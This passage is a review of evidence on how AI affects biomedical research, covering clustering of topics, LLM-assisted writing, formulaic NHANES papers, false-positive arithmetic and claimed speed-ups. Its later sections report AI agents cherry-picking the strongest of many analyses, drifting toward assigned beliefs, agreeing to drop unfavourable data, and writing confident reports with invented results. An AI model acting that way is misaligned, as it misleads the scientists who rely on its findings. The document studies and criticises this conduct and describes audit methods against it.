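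Broad use of a method would produce the same pattern. Suppose a cancer laboratory and a plant laboratory both use the same software to count cells in microscope images. Both cite the software paper, but neither has a reason to cite the other. Hao and colleagues report another result that fits this explanation. The distance from a paper to the farthest paper citing it was 3.46% greater on average for AI papers. They use this result to rule out the idea that each AI paper leads to narrower follow-up work, but it is also evidence that AI work spreads into a wider range of subjects.

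The engagement score also tends to fall as a paper gets more citations. If each citing paper cites one of the others on average, a paper with ten citations scores 22% (10 of 45 possible pairs) and a paper with twenty scores about 11% (20 of 190). AI papers get about twice as many citations as others, and Hao and colleagues report the gap by field, not for papers with equal numbers of citations. Some of the 22% gap they report may therefore come from the formula.

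They suspect that AI researchers are duplicating each other's work in "lonely crowds". Their evidence is a set of 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work. The closest pairs that didn't cite each other were 77% closer together than the closest pairs that did. But about 539 million pairs had no citation between them and only 52 million had one, and the larger group is more likely to include an extremely close pair. Two database entries for the same paper would also be very close and wouldn't cite each other. The typical pair without a citation was 18% farther apart than the typical pair with one.

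The evidence that attention is concentrated on a few papers is more straightforward. The Gini coefficient, which rises with inequality, was 0.754 for citations to AI papers and 0.690 for citations to others.

### Whether data explain the clustering

Hao and colleagues think AI papers cluster because AI needs data. By their account, reported in *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science* (Zhao, 2026), scientists build large datasets for popular problems, the datasets make AI attractive, and successful AI work brings more scientists to the same problems.

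To test this, the team compared 1,883 topics. AI was more common in topics where titles and abstracts often used words such as "data" and "dataset". The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 in 2015–2022 and 0.43 since then. AI use had correlations below 0.1 with how often a topic's papers were cited, how disruptive they were and how much priority funders gave the topic.

Counting words is a rough way to measure how much data a topic has. AI papers use the word "dataset" more often than other papers, so a topic with many AI papers will have a higher count even if it has no more data than other topics. This would have little effect where AI papers are rare, but it could matter in the topics that use AI most.

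The team also sorted topics into ten levels by how much data each seemed to have, and AI papers were still narrower than other papers within every level. If the amount of data explained all of the narrowing, the gap should have largely disappeared within each level. Data may explain which topics scientists use AI for, but something else, perhaps shared vocabulary, seems to make AI papers look alike within those topics.

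Fengli Xu, another member of the team, told Zhao that everyone wants to build on star papers such as AlphaFold, which leaves other fields unexplored. But Hill and Stein found that biologists moved towards less-studied proteins after AlphaFold was released. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, told Zhao that the best remedy for narrowing is to build better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. If data are the cause, that would make more sense than discouraging scientists from using AI.

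### AI papers that look more novel

Other researchers have found that AI papers are more novel. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) compared about 698,000 AI papers with 430,000 others from 2004 to 2024, across all subjects. One of their measures, recombinant novelty, is high when a paper cites journals that rarely appear together in reference lists. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field on this measure, after adjustment for factors such as year, field and number of references.

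Ding and colleagues warn that the result may be "partly (perhaps even largely) mechanical" for papers that use AI as a ready-made tool. A biologist who applies an image-recognition program to cells has to cite both computing and biology, an unusual combination whether or not the biology is new. The gap was indeed largest for papers that used existing AI models (19.1 points) and smaller for those that adapted a model to a scientific problem (12.0 points).

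Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar pattern in citations. Almost 75% of AI papers cited at least one work from computer science, compared with under 30% of other papers. Apart from computer science, AI papers in most fields were no more likely than others to cite work from any outside field. The possible exceptions were mostly medical fields, including cardiology, epidemiology and surgery, where AI may be connecting subjects more widely.

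Ding and colleagues also measured novelty by whether a paper introduced a new phrase that at least one later paper reused. Before adjustment, AI papers did this slightly less often than other papers (20.6% against 22.4%). After adjustment for field, year, number of authors and the number of phrases in the title and abstract, they were 5.0 percentage points more likely to do it. The difference was largest for papers that adapted AI models, at 10.2 points, and only 2.3 points for those that used existing models. New phrases are better evidence of new ideas than unusual references are, although some may be names for new software.

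### Topic concentration and retractions

Castro-Torres and colleagues' own results on breadth support Hao and colleagues. They used an LLM to find and classify the methods described in the abstracts of 227 million works. In most fields, the five most common topics made up a share of AI papers about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. AI papers also had lower entropy across topics. This result doesn't depend on embeddings, so it is an independent check. But some of the labels that OpenAlex attaches to AI papers, such as "Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition", describe a method rather than a scientific subject, so shared methods could be inflating this gap too.

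AI papers in most health fields were also more likely to be retracted. Apart from veterinary science, which had almost no retracted AI papers, the gap was smallest in dentistry, where journals retracted 0.92 of every 1,000 AI papers, compared with 0.44 of every 1,000 others. Results in the life sciences were more mixed. AI papers had the highest retraction rate in six of ten fields, but not in molecular biology or pharmacology.

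A higher retraction rate doesn't show that AI caused the errors. Papers that get more attention may also get more scrutiny, although Castro-Torres and colleagues still found a gap among papers cited at least once. Fraudsters may favour AI topics because they can produce a plausible analysis without doing an experiment. Retractions are also so rare that we can learn little from them about the typical AI paper. In the dentistry example, fewer than one in 1,000 AI papers has been retracted.

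### Why the measures disagree

These results look contradictory, but they answer different questions.

| Measure | Result for AI papers | What the measure compares |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge extent (Hao and colleagues) | 4.63% smaller | Papers in a batch with the batch's centre |
| Share in the top five topics (Castro-Torres and colleagues) | About 20 points higher | Papers in a group with each other |
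| Spread of follow-up work (Hao and colleagues) | 3.46% wider | Each paper with those that cite it |
| Unusual references (Ding and colleagues) | 16.1 points more likely | Each paper with the rest of the literature |
| New phrases (Ding and colleagues) | 5.0 points more likely | Each paper with earlier papers |

AI papers look narrow when analysts compare them with each other, but novel when they compare each one with the rest of the literature. Suppose twenty laboratories each apply the same kind of neural network to lung scans. Each paper cites both a computing journal and a lung journal, an unusual combination, so all twenty score highly for recombinant novelty. But they all cover the same topic, so as a group they have a small knowledge extent and low entropy. The same papers would therefore support both the claim that AI makes science more creative and the claim that it makes science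 narrower.

Evidence on LLMs is similarly divided. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that scientists who write with LLMs draw on more varied earlier work. Ding and colleagues cite a study of US research funding by Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), which found that AI-assisted proposals to the NIH were more likely to be funded but less distinct from earlier research. A scientist could easily read more widely and still propose something more conventional.

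Different measures of crowding can give different results. *Translating AI into scientific impact* (2026) measures how crowded a paper's surroundings are by its average distance from the 50 most similar papers. If scientists published twice as many papers on the same range of topics, each paper would have closer neighbours, so the field would look more crowded by this measure. It would look no narrower if measured by the papers' average distance from the centre of the field.

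To find out whether AI narrows biomedical research, analysts need to follow whole fields over time, including scientists who don't use AI. Bao and colleagues did this for medicine but couldn't separate AI from other causes. The AlphaFold studies come closer to doing so because they have a comparison group. To make similar comparisons for other tools, analysts would need a record of when each tool became available and which diseases or genes it helped with most.

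## Mass-produced papers and false findings

Studies of research output and topics can't show whether AI is filling journals with errors. AI has made it much easier to write a paper and to test another idea on data that others collected. Several teams have audited the biomedical literature for signs of both.

### Traces of LLMs in the text

It is hard to tell whether an LLM helped write a particular abstract, but the words LLMs overuse stand out across large numbers of abstracts. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in 15.1 million abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. They extended each word's 2021–2022 trend to 2024 and compared this forecast with the word's actual frequency. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. Earlier surges had involved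 words about particular subjects, such as Ebola or the pandemic, but nearly all the excess words in 2024 were stylistic.

If the share of abstracts containing the word "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, an LLM probably processed at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Kobak and colleagues pooled many such words and raised this minimum to 13.5%, or about 200,000 papers a year.

The true figure is probably much higher, because some abstracts would have contained these words anyway. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, allow for this with a better formula:

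share of papers using an LLM ≥ (q − p) ÷ (1 − p),

where q is the share of papers that contain a marker word and p is the share expected without LLMs. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but only 67% of abstracts could have gained the word, so the minimum is 25%. Using larger sets of words and the full text of open-access papers, they estimate that LLMs had a hand in 52% of papers in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

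A paper counts towards the 89% even if an LLM polished only one paragraph. In passages of equal length, signs of LLM use appeared in 68% of Discussion sections but only 32% of Methods sections. Much of this use is probably for help with English, since the 2025 estimate was 37% in mainly English-speaking countries and 72% elsewhere. Scientists may also have copied the style of LLMs in their own writing, which would inflate the figure. Still, the timing and the type of words are hard to explain by anything other than LLMs, though neither is evidence of whether a paper's findings are true.

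### More preprints and less informative prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how scientists' output changed after they started using LLMs. They analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024, including 221,000 on bioRxiv, a server for biology. To train a detector, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT. They dated each author's adoption to the first paper the detector flagged. After adopting LLMs, authors on bioRxiv posted 52.9% more papers than similar authors who hadn't. The increase was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if LLMs save the most time for people writing in a second language.

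The adoption date is a weak point because the detector can flag authors only when they post something. The recorded date will therefore often coincide with the start of a productive period, such as when a big dataset is ready. Kusumegi and colleagues say they do not establish cause.

They also found that preprints with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of an LLM, but less likely to if they were LLM-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors can no longer treat sophisticated prose as a rough sign of careful work.

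This doesn't show that LLM help makes research worse. The most ornate text may come from authors who pasted in the LLM's wording unedited, and they may have been careless in the laboratory too. Publication by June 2024 is also a rough test of quality, since preprints often take more than six months to reach a journal.

### One health survey and hundreds of similar papers

The clearest signs of mass production are in papers that use NHANES, a US government survey that examines and interviews around 10,000 people in each two-year cycle. The data are free, and the latest release has over 700 variables. Ready-made code can download and analyse the data, so anyone can test whether a variable is linked to a disease.

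Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers that did this with a single factor and a single condition, and found 341. Researchers published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers linking it to factors ranging from vitamin C to an overactive bladder. Each reported a statistically significant result. When Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and corrected for their number, only 13 stayed significant. The other 15 links may still be real, but the evidence for them is much weaker than it looked. The correction may also be too lenient, because it doesn't count links that researchers tested but didn't publish.

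Many authors also used only part of the data. Of 14 papers on one blood measure of inflammation, ten left out some of the available years. Two of those ten tested whether the measure was linked to diabetes, one using 2003–2018 and the other 2017–2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. Choosing which years to include can turn a weak result into a significant one, but readers can't tell from the papers whether anyone did this on purpose.

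The link to AI is circumstantial. Suchak and colleagues did not test the papers for LLM text, and the jump from about four papers to 33 came in 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release that November. Ready-made code and paper mills, which sell authorship of mass-produced papers, could have started the boom without LLMs, though LLMs may have sped it up later.

A follow-up paper, *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025), counted NHANES papers that tested the same factor against the same outcome in essentially the same population. There were 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. The team also had LLMs rewrite three of these papers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and plagiarism software found no single source that matched more than 5% of the text, the usual level for concern.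 This shows that LLMs could easily produce such duplicates, but it doesn't establish how many of the published ones they produced.

Weak papers can outnumber a better one. Three of the NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, and the more careful analysis had two.

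The problem extends well beyond NHANES. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used trends up to 2022 to forecast how many papers would draw on each of 36 health datasets. Of the 31 datasets with enough history to use, nine far exceeded their forecasts, when about one would be expected to do so by chance. Together, the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. Titles also became more alike. Among papers using CDC WONDER, a US government database, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

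But the 11,577 papers were unexpected, not necessarily false. Spick and colleagues did not read them individually, and one of the nine datasets, UK Biobank, had released new data that justified new papers. The surges also began in different years, with NHANES papers taking off in 2023 and papers using a database of drug side effects in 2024. This looks more like people discovering one easy dataset after another than a single shock from ChatGPT. Whatever the cause, the papers have to be reviewed, and Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, mention reports of similar manuscripts overwhelming some journals.

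### How cheap tests multiply false findings

Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. So when there is no real effect, about one test in twenty still gives a significant result. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose researchers test 100 hypotheses, of which 10 are true, with 80% power. On average, they detect 8 of the true ones and get false positives from 5% of the other 90, or 4.5, so 36% of their findings are false. If AI lets them test 1,000 hypotheses, but still only 10 are true, they again detect 8 but get 49.5 false positives. Now 86% of their findings are false, even though nobody has cheated and each test is as reliable as before.

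| Hypotheses tested | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, of which 10 are true | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 1,000, of which 10 are true | 8 | 49.5 | 86% |
| The same 1,000, with a threshold corrected for 1,000 tests | About 1 | 0.05 | Under 5% |
| The same 1,000, with each finding retested on new people | 6.4 | 2.5 | 28% |
| 1,000, of which 100 are true | 80 | 45 | 36% |

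The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. It removes almost all the false findings, but with the same number of participants, power drops from 80% to about 10%, so researchers miss nine of the ten real effects. Restoring the power would take about three times as many participants. Researchers also need to know how many tests there were in total, and 28 teams that each publish one link to depression never add up their tests.

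Replication preserves more of the true findings. One retest cuts the share of findings that are false from 86% to 28%, and a second cuts it to about 2% and still keeps 5 of the original 8 true findings. The retests have to use new participants, though, because six papers on the same NHANES participants can all pick up the same fluke.

The last row of the table is the most important for judging AI. The 86% depends on all 900 extra hypotheses being wrong. If AI supplied 1,000 hypotheses as likely to be true as the original 100, 36% of findings would still be false, but there would be ten times as many false findings. If half of its hypotheses were true, only about 6% of findings would be false. A model that ranks candidates well can therefore make the literature more reliable, while a program that tests every pair of variables in a survey will make it less reliable.

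### Agents that try a hundred analyses

A single hypothesis can also produce many tests. An analyst can drop some participants, change the years or adjust for different factors, and then report whichever version looks best. This is called p-hacking when analysts do it to reach significance, but they can also drift into it without noticing. Five independent tries raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to 23%. In the first example, that means about 20 false findings instead of 4.5. (Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real increase would be smaller.)

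AI agents readily test many relationships and report the strongest. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in a dataset of 100 people. It compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest result, that better-educated people had fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Even ten variables would give 45 pairs, and if the tests were independent, there would be about a 58% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck.

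Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested whether the opinion an AI agent is given affects what it finds. They gave agents the same data and question but different opinions, for example that coffee is good or bad for health. They told every agent to be rigorous. Each agent tried 100 analyses over ten rounds and chose one to report.

On all four questions, including coffee (using NHANES) and gut bacteria and body weight, the agents' results leaned towards their assigned beliefs. The results started out almost identical and diverged with each round. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, two agents saw nearly the same negative estimate. One accepted it, while the other, assigned to favour immigration, attributed it to differences between countries and added more controls. The two sides still disagreed even after the team scrambled the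 immigration data so that there was nothing to find.

AI reviewers passed 86% of the reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that beliefs alone made only a modest difference across nearly 5,000 runs on three non-biomedical datasets. Explicit pressure mattered far more. Agents strongly encouraged to find support for a hypothesis did so 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible. Miao and colleagues' agents may have been easier to sway because they had to try 100 analyses and pick one, which gave their beliefs many chances to influence the result.

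Users do apply this kind of pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps analyse experiments, though not biomedical ones. In some sessions the agent suggested removing days with unfavourable results, and users sometimes got it to agree to exclude a particular date by asking whether there was a valid reason to do so.

Scientists can guard against p-hacking by registering their analysis plan in advance. Preregistration works badly if an LLM produces or labels the data, because a researcher can privately try many prompts and then register the one that gave the result they wanted. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) therefore proposes committing to a plan before the LLM that will carry it out is available.

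### Generated data mistaken for observations

All these analyses start from real measurements, but generative AI can also fill in missing measurements or create artificial patients. In *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist*, Öz (2026) describes the work of the computational biologist Thomas Burger, who separates AI output that researchers will test from output they treat as evidence. If a model suggests a useless drug, the experiment will fail and the laboratory loses some time, but if the model adds a pattern to the data, researchers may report that pattern as a discovery. The model could also blur a real effect so much that nobody notices it.

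Artificial patients can make weak evidence look strong even if the model copies the real ones accurately. In a hypothetical trial of 100 people, the treated group does slightly better, with a p-value of 0.42. A model trained on their data then generates 900 similar patients. If an analyst counts all 1,000 as real, the p-value falls to about 0.01, even though the generated patients add no new evidence about the treatment.

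Sometimes software reports results without any data, which is less safe than crashing because people notice a crash. *Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) describes a tool for agents that was meant to read a person's genes and recommend drug doses. Given an empty file, it reported that everything was normal and recommended doses for 51 drugs. The developers have since fixed it so that it stops with an error message. In Bertran and colleagues' pilot runs, some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results.

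### Whether more papers could slow science

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI could slow science even if it helps individual scientists. Their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?*, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, starts from what they call the production-progress paradox: the number of papers has grown exponentially, but by most available measures progress has not kept up. In a 2025 submission to two US senators, Princeton University's *Response to ASAP Request for Information*, they point out that disruptive papers make up a shrinking share of the total and that Nobel Prizes increasingly reward decades-old work.

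Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if writing papers isn't what holds science back, writing them faster won't help and may do harm. Reviewers have more to read, errors slip through, and later researchers build on them. Kapoor and Narayanan have collected errors in over 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. A common error is including test data in a model's training, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. They also cite a review of more than 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI, none of which produced a clinically useful tool.

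Requarth (2026) argues in *AI won't fix a broken system* that incentives are to blame. Universities reward papers and grants because they are easy to count, and AI helps scientists produce more of both. On this view, the boom in NHANES papers is the expected result of giving scientists a cheap new tool while still rewarding them for quantity.

The argument is strongest on the harm errors cause and weakest on the overall trend. The slowdown, if there is one, began long before LLMs, so it isn't evidence of how they affect progress. Measures such as disruption are also contested. The 600 papers come from reviews that looked for errors, so they can't be used to estimate how common errors are in AI papers generally. Most of these papers also involve older machine learning. A glut of bad papers does less harm if scientists ignore them, although the citations to the vitamin D papers suggest they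 don't always.

AI can also find errors, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves want funders to support tools for this. Bertran and colleagues had an AI auditor read the complete record of every run, including the code and its output. It rejected a third of the runs, and 57% of those in which the agent was under the strongest pressure to find support. Miao and colleagues' reviewers saw only a summary of each analysis and passed most of the analyses, even though their conclusions conflicted. The two groups used different standards, but the contrast makes sense because a summary doesn't show the analyses that an agent tried and left out.

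Miao and colleagues also use agents to estimate what those missing analyses would have shown. The agents run thousands of reasonable analyses of the same data, and the team calculates an "m-value" for the published result:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low).

A result with an m-value below 0.05 is among the most extreme 5%. If researchers picked reasonable analyses at random, 5% of their results would fall there. In an earlier study of immigration and welfare by 42 human teams, 13.5% of results did, which suggests that some teams had favoured striking results. The whole check cost about $100, so checking all 156 pairings that Maupin and colleagues found duplicated in the NHANES literature would cost about $16,000.

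An extreme result may be correct. The careful vitamin D study might well look extreme beside thousands of simpler analyses because it adjusted for things that most analysts ignore. Someone who understands the subject still has to decide which analysis is best. Corpas and colleagues expect this kind of checking to become the new bottleneck in genomics, since agents can produce results faster than people can review them.

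Finding an error doesn't remove it from the literature either. Suchak and colleagues cite a study of papers in which readers had publicly identified serious problems. In most cases, the journal never issued a correction.

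## Scientists' reports of time saved and estimates of project speed

Checking AI output for errors reduces the time AI saves. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined both the time saved and the time spent checking. They surveyed 637 scientists, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and catalogued more than 2,600 specialised models. Most of the team are from Google and Google DeepMind, and some are from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

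### Seven hours a week

About three-quarters of the scientists surveyed, all from the US and UK, said AI saved them time. The average saving was 6.9 hours a week, according to a Chinese summary of the survey, DeepTech深科技's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026). Someone who works 45 hours a week would finish work that used to take about 52 hours, a gain of roughly 15%. If the average leaves out the quarter who reported no saving, the gain across the whole sample is smaller.

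The scientists put most of the time they saved back into research. Nearly 30% went to producing more output, about 20% to experiments and data collection, and about another 20% to harder questions.

Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that 89% of the scientists who saved time with AI spent more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. For a saving of 6.9 hours a week, a quarter is about 1.7 hours.

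*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. A computer can check a mathematical proof at almost no cost, but Zitnik says a biomedical test is slow and expensive and often gives only part of the answer. The life-science figure may overstate the checking that AI adds, because it may include experiments that biologists needed to run anyway, such as testing a predicted protein in cells.

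The 6.9-hour estimate is probably too high for scientists in general. The team recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Nearly 47% of the sample used AI every day, and 7% used it rarely or never. The scientists also had to guess how long their work would have taken without AI.

Fifteen of the 18 authors list Google or Google DeepMind as an affiliation, and Google sells some of these tools. But the authors also published less flattering results alongside the time savings, including the amount of checking involved.

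### More ideas than experiments

About 44% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their main bottleneck had shifted over the past two years towards later steps, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. When asked what held research back most, scientists most often chose physical experiments and data collection (24% overall and 30% in the physical sciences and engineering).

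DeepTech深科技 reports that about 360,000 of the Gemini interactions looked like real research tasks, and 42% of those involved quantitative analysis or modelling. A biologist might have an LLM write the analysis code and get a protein structure from AlphaFold, but someone still has to grow the cells. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratory automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

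AI may not be the only reason for the backlog. A laboratory that lost staff or funding would also have more untested ideas, and the survey has no comparison group of similar scientists without AI.

A laboratory that can run ten experiments can benefit if its list grows from 10 ideas to 100, provided it can tell which ten are best. Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the quality of the hypotheses, but that many seemed worth considering.

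In the same survey, more than 60% of the scientists said AI had broadened their research or made it more ambitious. But nearly half said it encouraged safer, more incremental projects in their own work, and fewer than 30% said it made them more willing to take on risky, unfamiliar ones.

These answers can both be true. AI makes it easier to read about other fields, but when scientists have many more ideas than they can test, they may choose the ones with plenty of data and a clear test. A growing backlog could then narrow research even if the ideas in it are varied. The answers are only opinions, but they are consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that scientists preferred the AI hypotheses they thought most likely to be true.

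### Surveys by OpenAI and Anthropic

Users of a ChatGPT plan for academics reported much larger gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (*Science at the Frontier*, 2026) studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on the plan, and OpenAI surveyed 251 of them. On average, respondents thought they worked about 1.9 times as fast with AI at the same quality (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么*, 2026). They estimated that without AI, coding would take nearly three times as long and developing ideas twice as long (许, *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, 2026).

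A 1.9-fold speed-up can save a scientist as little as seven hours a week, because it applies only to the work done with AI. If a scientist spends 7.7 hours a week on that work, it would take 14.6 hours without AI, so the saving is 6.9 hours.

The people in OpenAI's sample are probably even more enthusiastic about AI than those in Google's, because they had all signed up for the plan. All three authors have ties to OpenAI, including Liao, a paid contractor. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, quoted by 许, doubts the reported gains because people judge their own productivity poorly, especially if they like AI.

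About 45% of those surveyed said checking or correcting AI's answers limited its value. The message records are better evidence here because they don't rely on memory. In them, scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed more expertise. However, software classified the messages to protect privacy, so nobody could read them to confirm the labels.

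Nearly everyone surveyed (98%) expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, and about half thought some discoveries would come three to six years earlier than without it. These forecasts are weak evidence because they come from people who already like the technology. Some of the boldest claims about research agents rely on similar opinions. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that early users' estimates are the basis for the claim that Kosmos, a newer system from the makers of Robin, does six months of research in a day.

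Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), says the team also surveyed 528 researchers and built an economic model. The researchers considered generating ideas and collecting data most important, but used Claude mainly for analysis and writing.

In the economic model, current AI roughly doubles research output in statistics and computer science. If AI did every step except the physical ones, output in those fields could rise 15- or 16-fold. The team presents these numbers as scenarios, not forecasts. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

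Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, a project could go 16 times faster only if the remaining steps had taken no more than about 6% of the original time. Laboratory work alone takes far more than that in most experimental biology.

### What the speed-up factors count

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimated how much faster a whole biomedical project could go. They found 20 speed-up factors in 16 publications and from these chose a doubling, for both mental and laboratory work, to represent current AI. For a much more advanced future AI, they chose a factor of 100 for mental work and 25 for laboratory work.

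Some of the evidence for the doubling comes from research, such as a robotic system that made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. But the review also draws on figures for consulting (1.3 times faster), professional writing (1.7) and coding (2.2), and the coding figure comes from GitHub's report on its own product. Hebenstreit and colleagues consider a doubling already achievable, partly because one company claims to have found a drug candidate in 18 months.

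Some of the largest reported speed-ups depend on how studies count human time. The agent BioResearcher completed a computer-based research cycle in about 8 hours, compared with 7 to 14 weeks for people, and the review reports a speed-up of 150 to 300 times. That figure measures how much sooner the result arrives, because it counts every hour of those weeks, including nights and weekends. The labour saved is better measured in working hours. At 40 hours a week, people would have worked for 280 to 560 hours, which is 35 to 70 times as long as the agent took.

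Speeding up individual steps doesn't necessarily make the whole project fast. One cloud laboratory, which runs experiments for remote customers, claims to produce publication-quality data 90 times faster than usual. By its own figures, the average time to publication fell only from 1.96 years to one year. A protein-engineering project took six months with AI and automated testing, compared with the usual six to twelve. The team thought continuous operation could cut this to one or two weeks in the best case, but the project had to wait for deliveries.

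### A 36-month project

Hebenstreit and colleagues apply these factors to their 36-month example, which has 24 months of mental work and 12 of laboratory work, including 3 that biology makes impossible to shorten. The table shows how many months the project takes with each combination. In the extreme case, mental work goes 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster, except in those 3 months.

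| | Laboratory work unchanged | Laboratory work 2 times faster | Laboratory work 25 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental work unchanged | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Mental work 2 times faster | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Mental work 100 times faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

The 3.6-month estimate assumes that nine of the 12 laboratory months can be shortened. In a study of slow-growing tumours in mice, all 12 might be fixed. The project would then take 12.2 months even if mental work became a hundred times faster, and only a week less if that work took no time at all.

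The formula behind these figures also counts ethics approval and publication as mental work. Those two steps together take roughly 8 to 11 months, according to averages the team cites. The next table applies the formula to the same 36-month project, but with more of the time fixed. It uses the lower figure for approval and publication.

| Time that AI can't shorten | Everything else 2 times faster | Everything else at the extreme factors |
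|---|---|---|
| 3 months of biology | 19.5 months | 3.6 months |
| 3 months of biology and 8 of approval and publication | 23.5 months | 11.5 months |
| All 12 laboratory months | 24.0 months | 12.2 months |
| All 12 laboratory months and 8 of approval and publication | 28.0 months | 20.2 months |

At twofold speed, the most pessimistic assumptions add less than nine months to a project. The same assumptions reduce the overall speed-up from tenfold to less than twofold when applied to the most extreme speed-up factors. The extreme result therefore depends far more on which parts of a project can't be shortened than on whether AI makes mental work 50 or 100 times faster.

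The last row may be too pessimistic. Other scientists can read a preprint months before a journal publishes it. A team can also work on a second project while it waits for approval or for cells to grow, so AI could help a laboratory finish more projects a year even if each one took nearly as long as before.

The formula also assumes that the project needs the same experiments with or without AI. Suppose the 12 laboratory months consist of three four-month experiments, and the first two test wrong hypotheses. If AI helped the team start with the right hypothesis, it would save eight months without speeding up any experiment. Bad suggestions would add experiments and lengthen the project. Choosing hypotheses well could therefore matter more to an experimental biologist than writing them quickly.

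### The doubts of eight experts

Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight biomedical researchers about projects they had led from conception to publication in leading journals. These projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the one in the example. Mental work took 52 of those months and laboratory work about 20. If laboratory work could not go faster, the average project would still take about 20.5 months even if mental work went a hundred times faster.

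Most of the experts thought the extreme factors were too high for the central parts of research. All seven who rated experimental design said so, as did seven of the eight who rated running experiments and seven of the eight who rated generating hypotheses. They weren't asked to rate the twofold scenario, so their answers don't show whether they would have accepted it.

The experts were more open to large gains in administration. Four of seven found a hundredfold speedup plausible for ethics approval, four of eight for preparing manuscripts and three of eight for publication. The rest were split between thinking it too high and too low. But one expert said that neither the speed of peer review nor co-authors' response times could change. Another wrote that "the blood sampling of 200 individuals simply takes a definite time".

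Running experiments, publishing and analysing data took the most time in the experts' projects. Reading and synthesising the literature took some of the least, although it has some of the largest reported speed-ups. If reading takes two months of a 72-month project, doing it 300 times faster shortens the project by less than 3%.

The experts also rated what might limit faster research. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new results at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Most considered the need for humans to set the direction of research a minor or insignificant limit. Eight people can't represent biomedicine, and Hebenstreit and colleagues describe the exercise as exploratory. Still, the concern about absorbing results is reasonable, given how many extra papers reviewers already have to read.

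### Randomised trials

A randomised trial avoids much of the guesswork in surveys because chance decides who gets the AI. The best-known trial in a research laboratory, however, turned out to be untrustworthy. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that a large company had given an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI helps.

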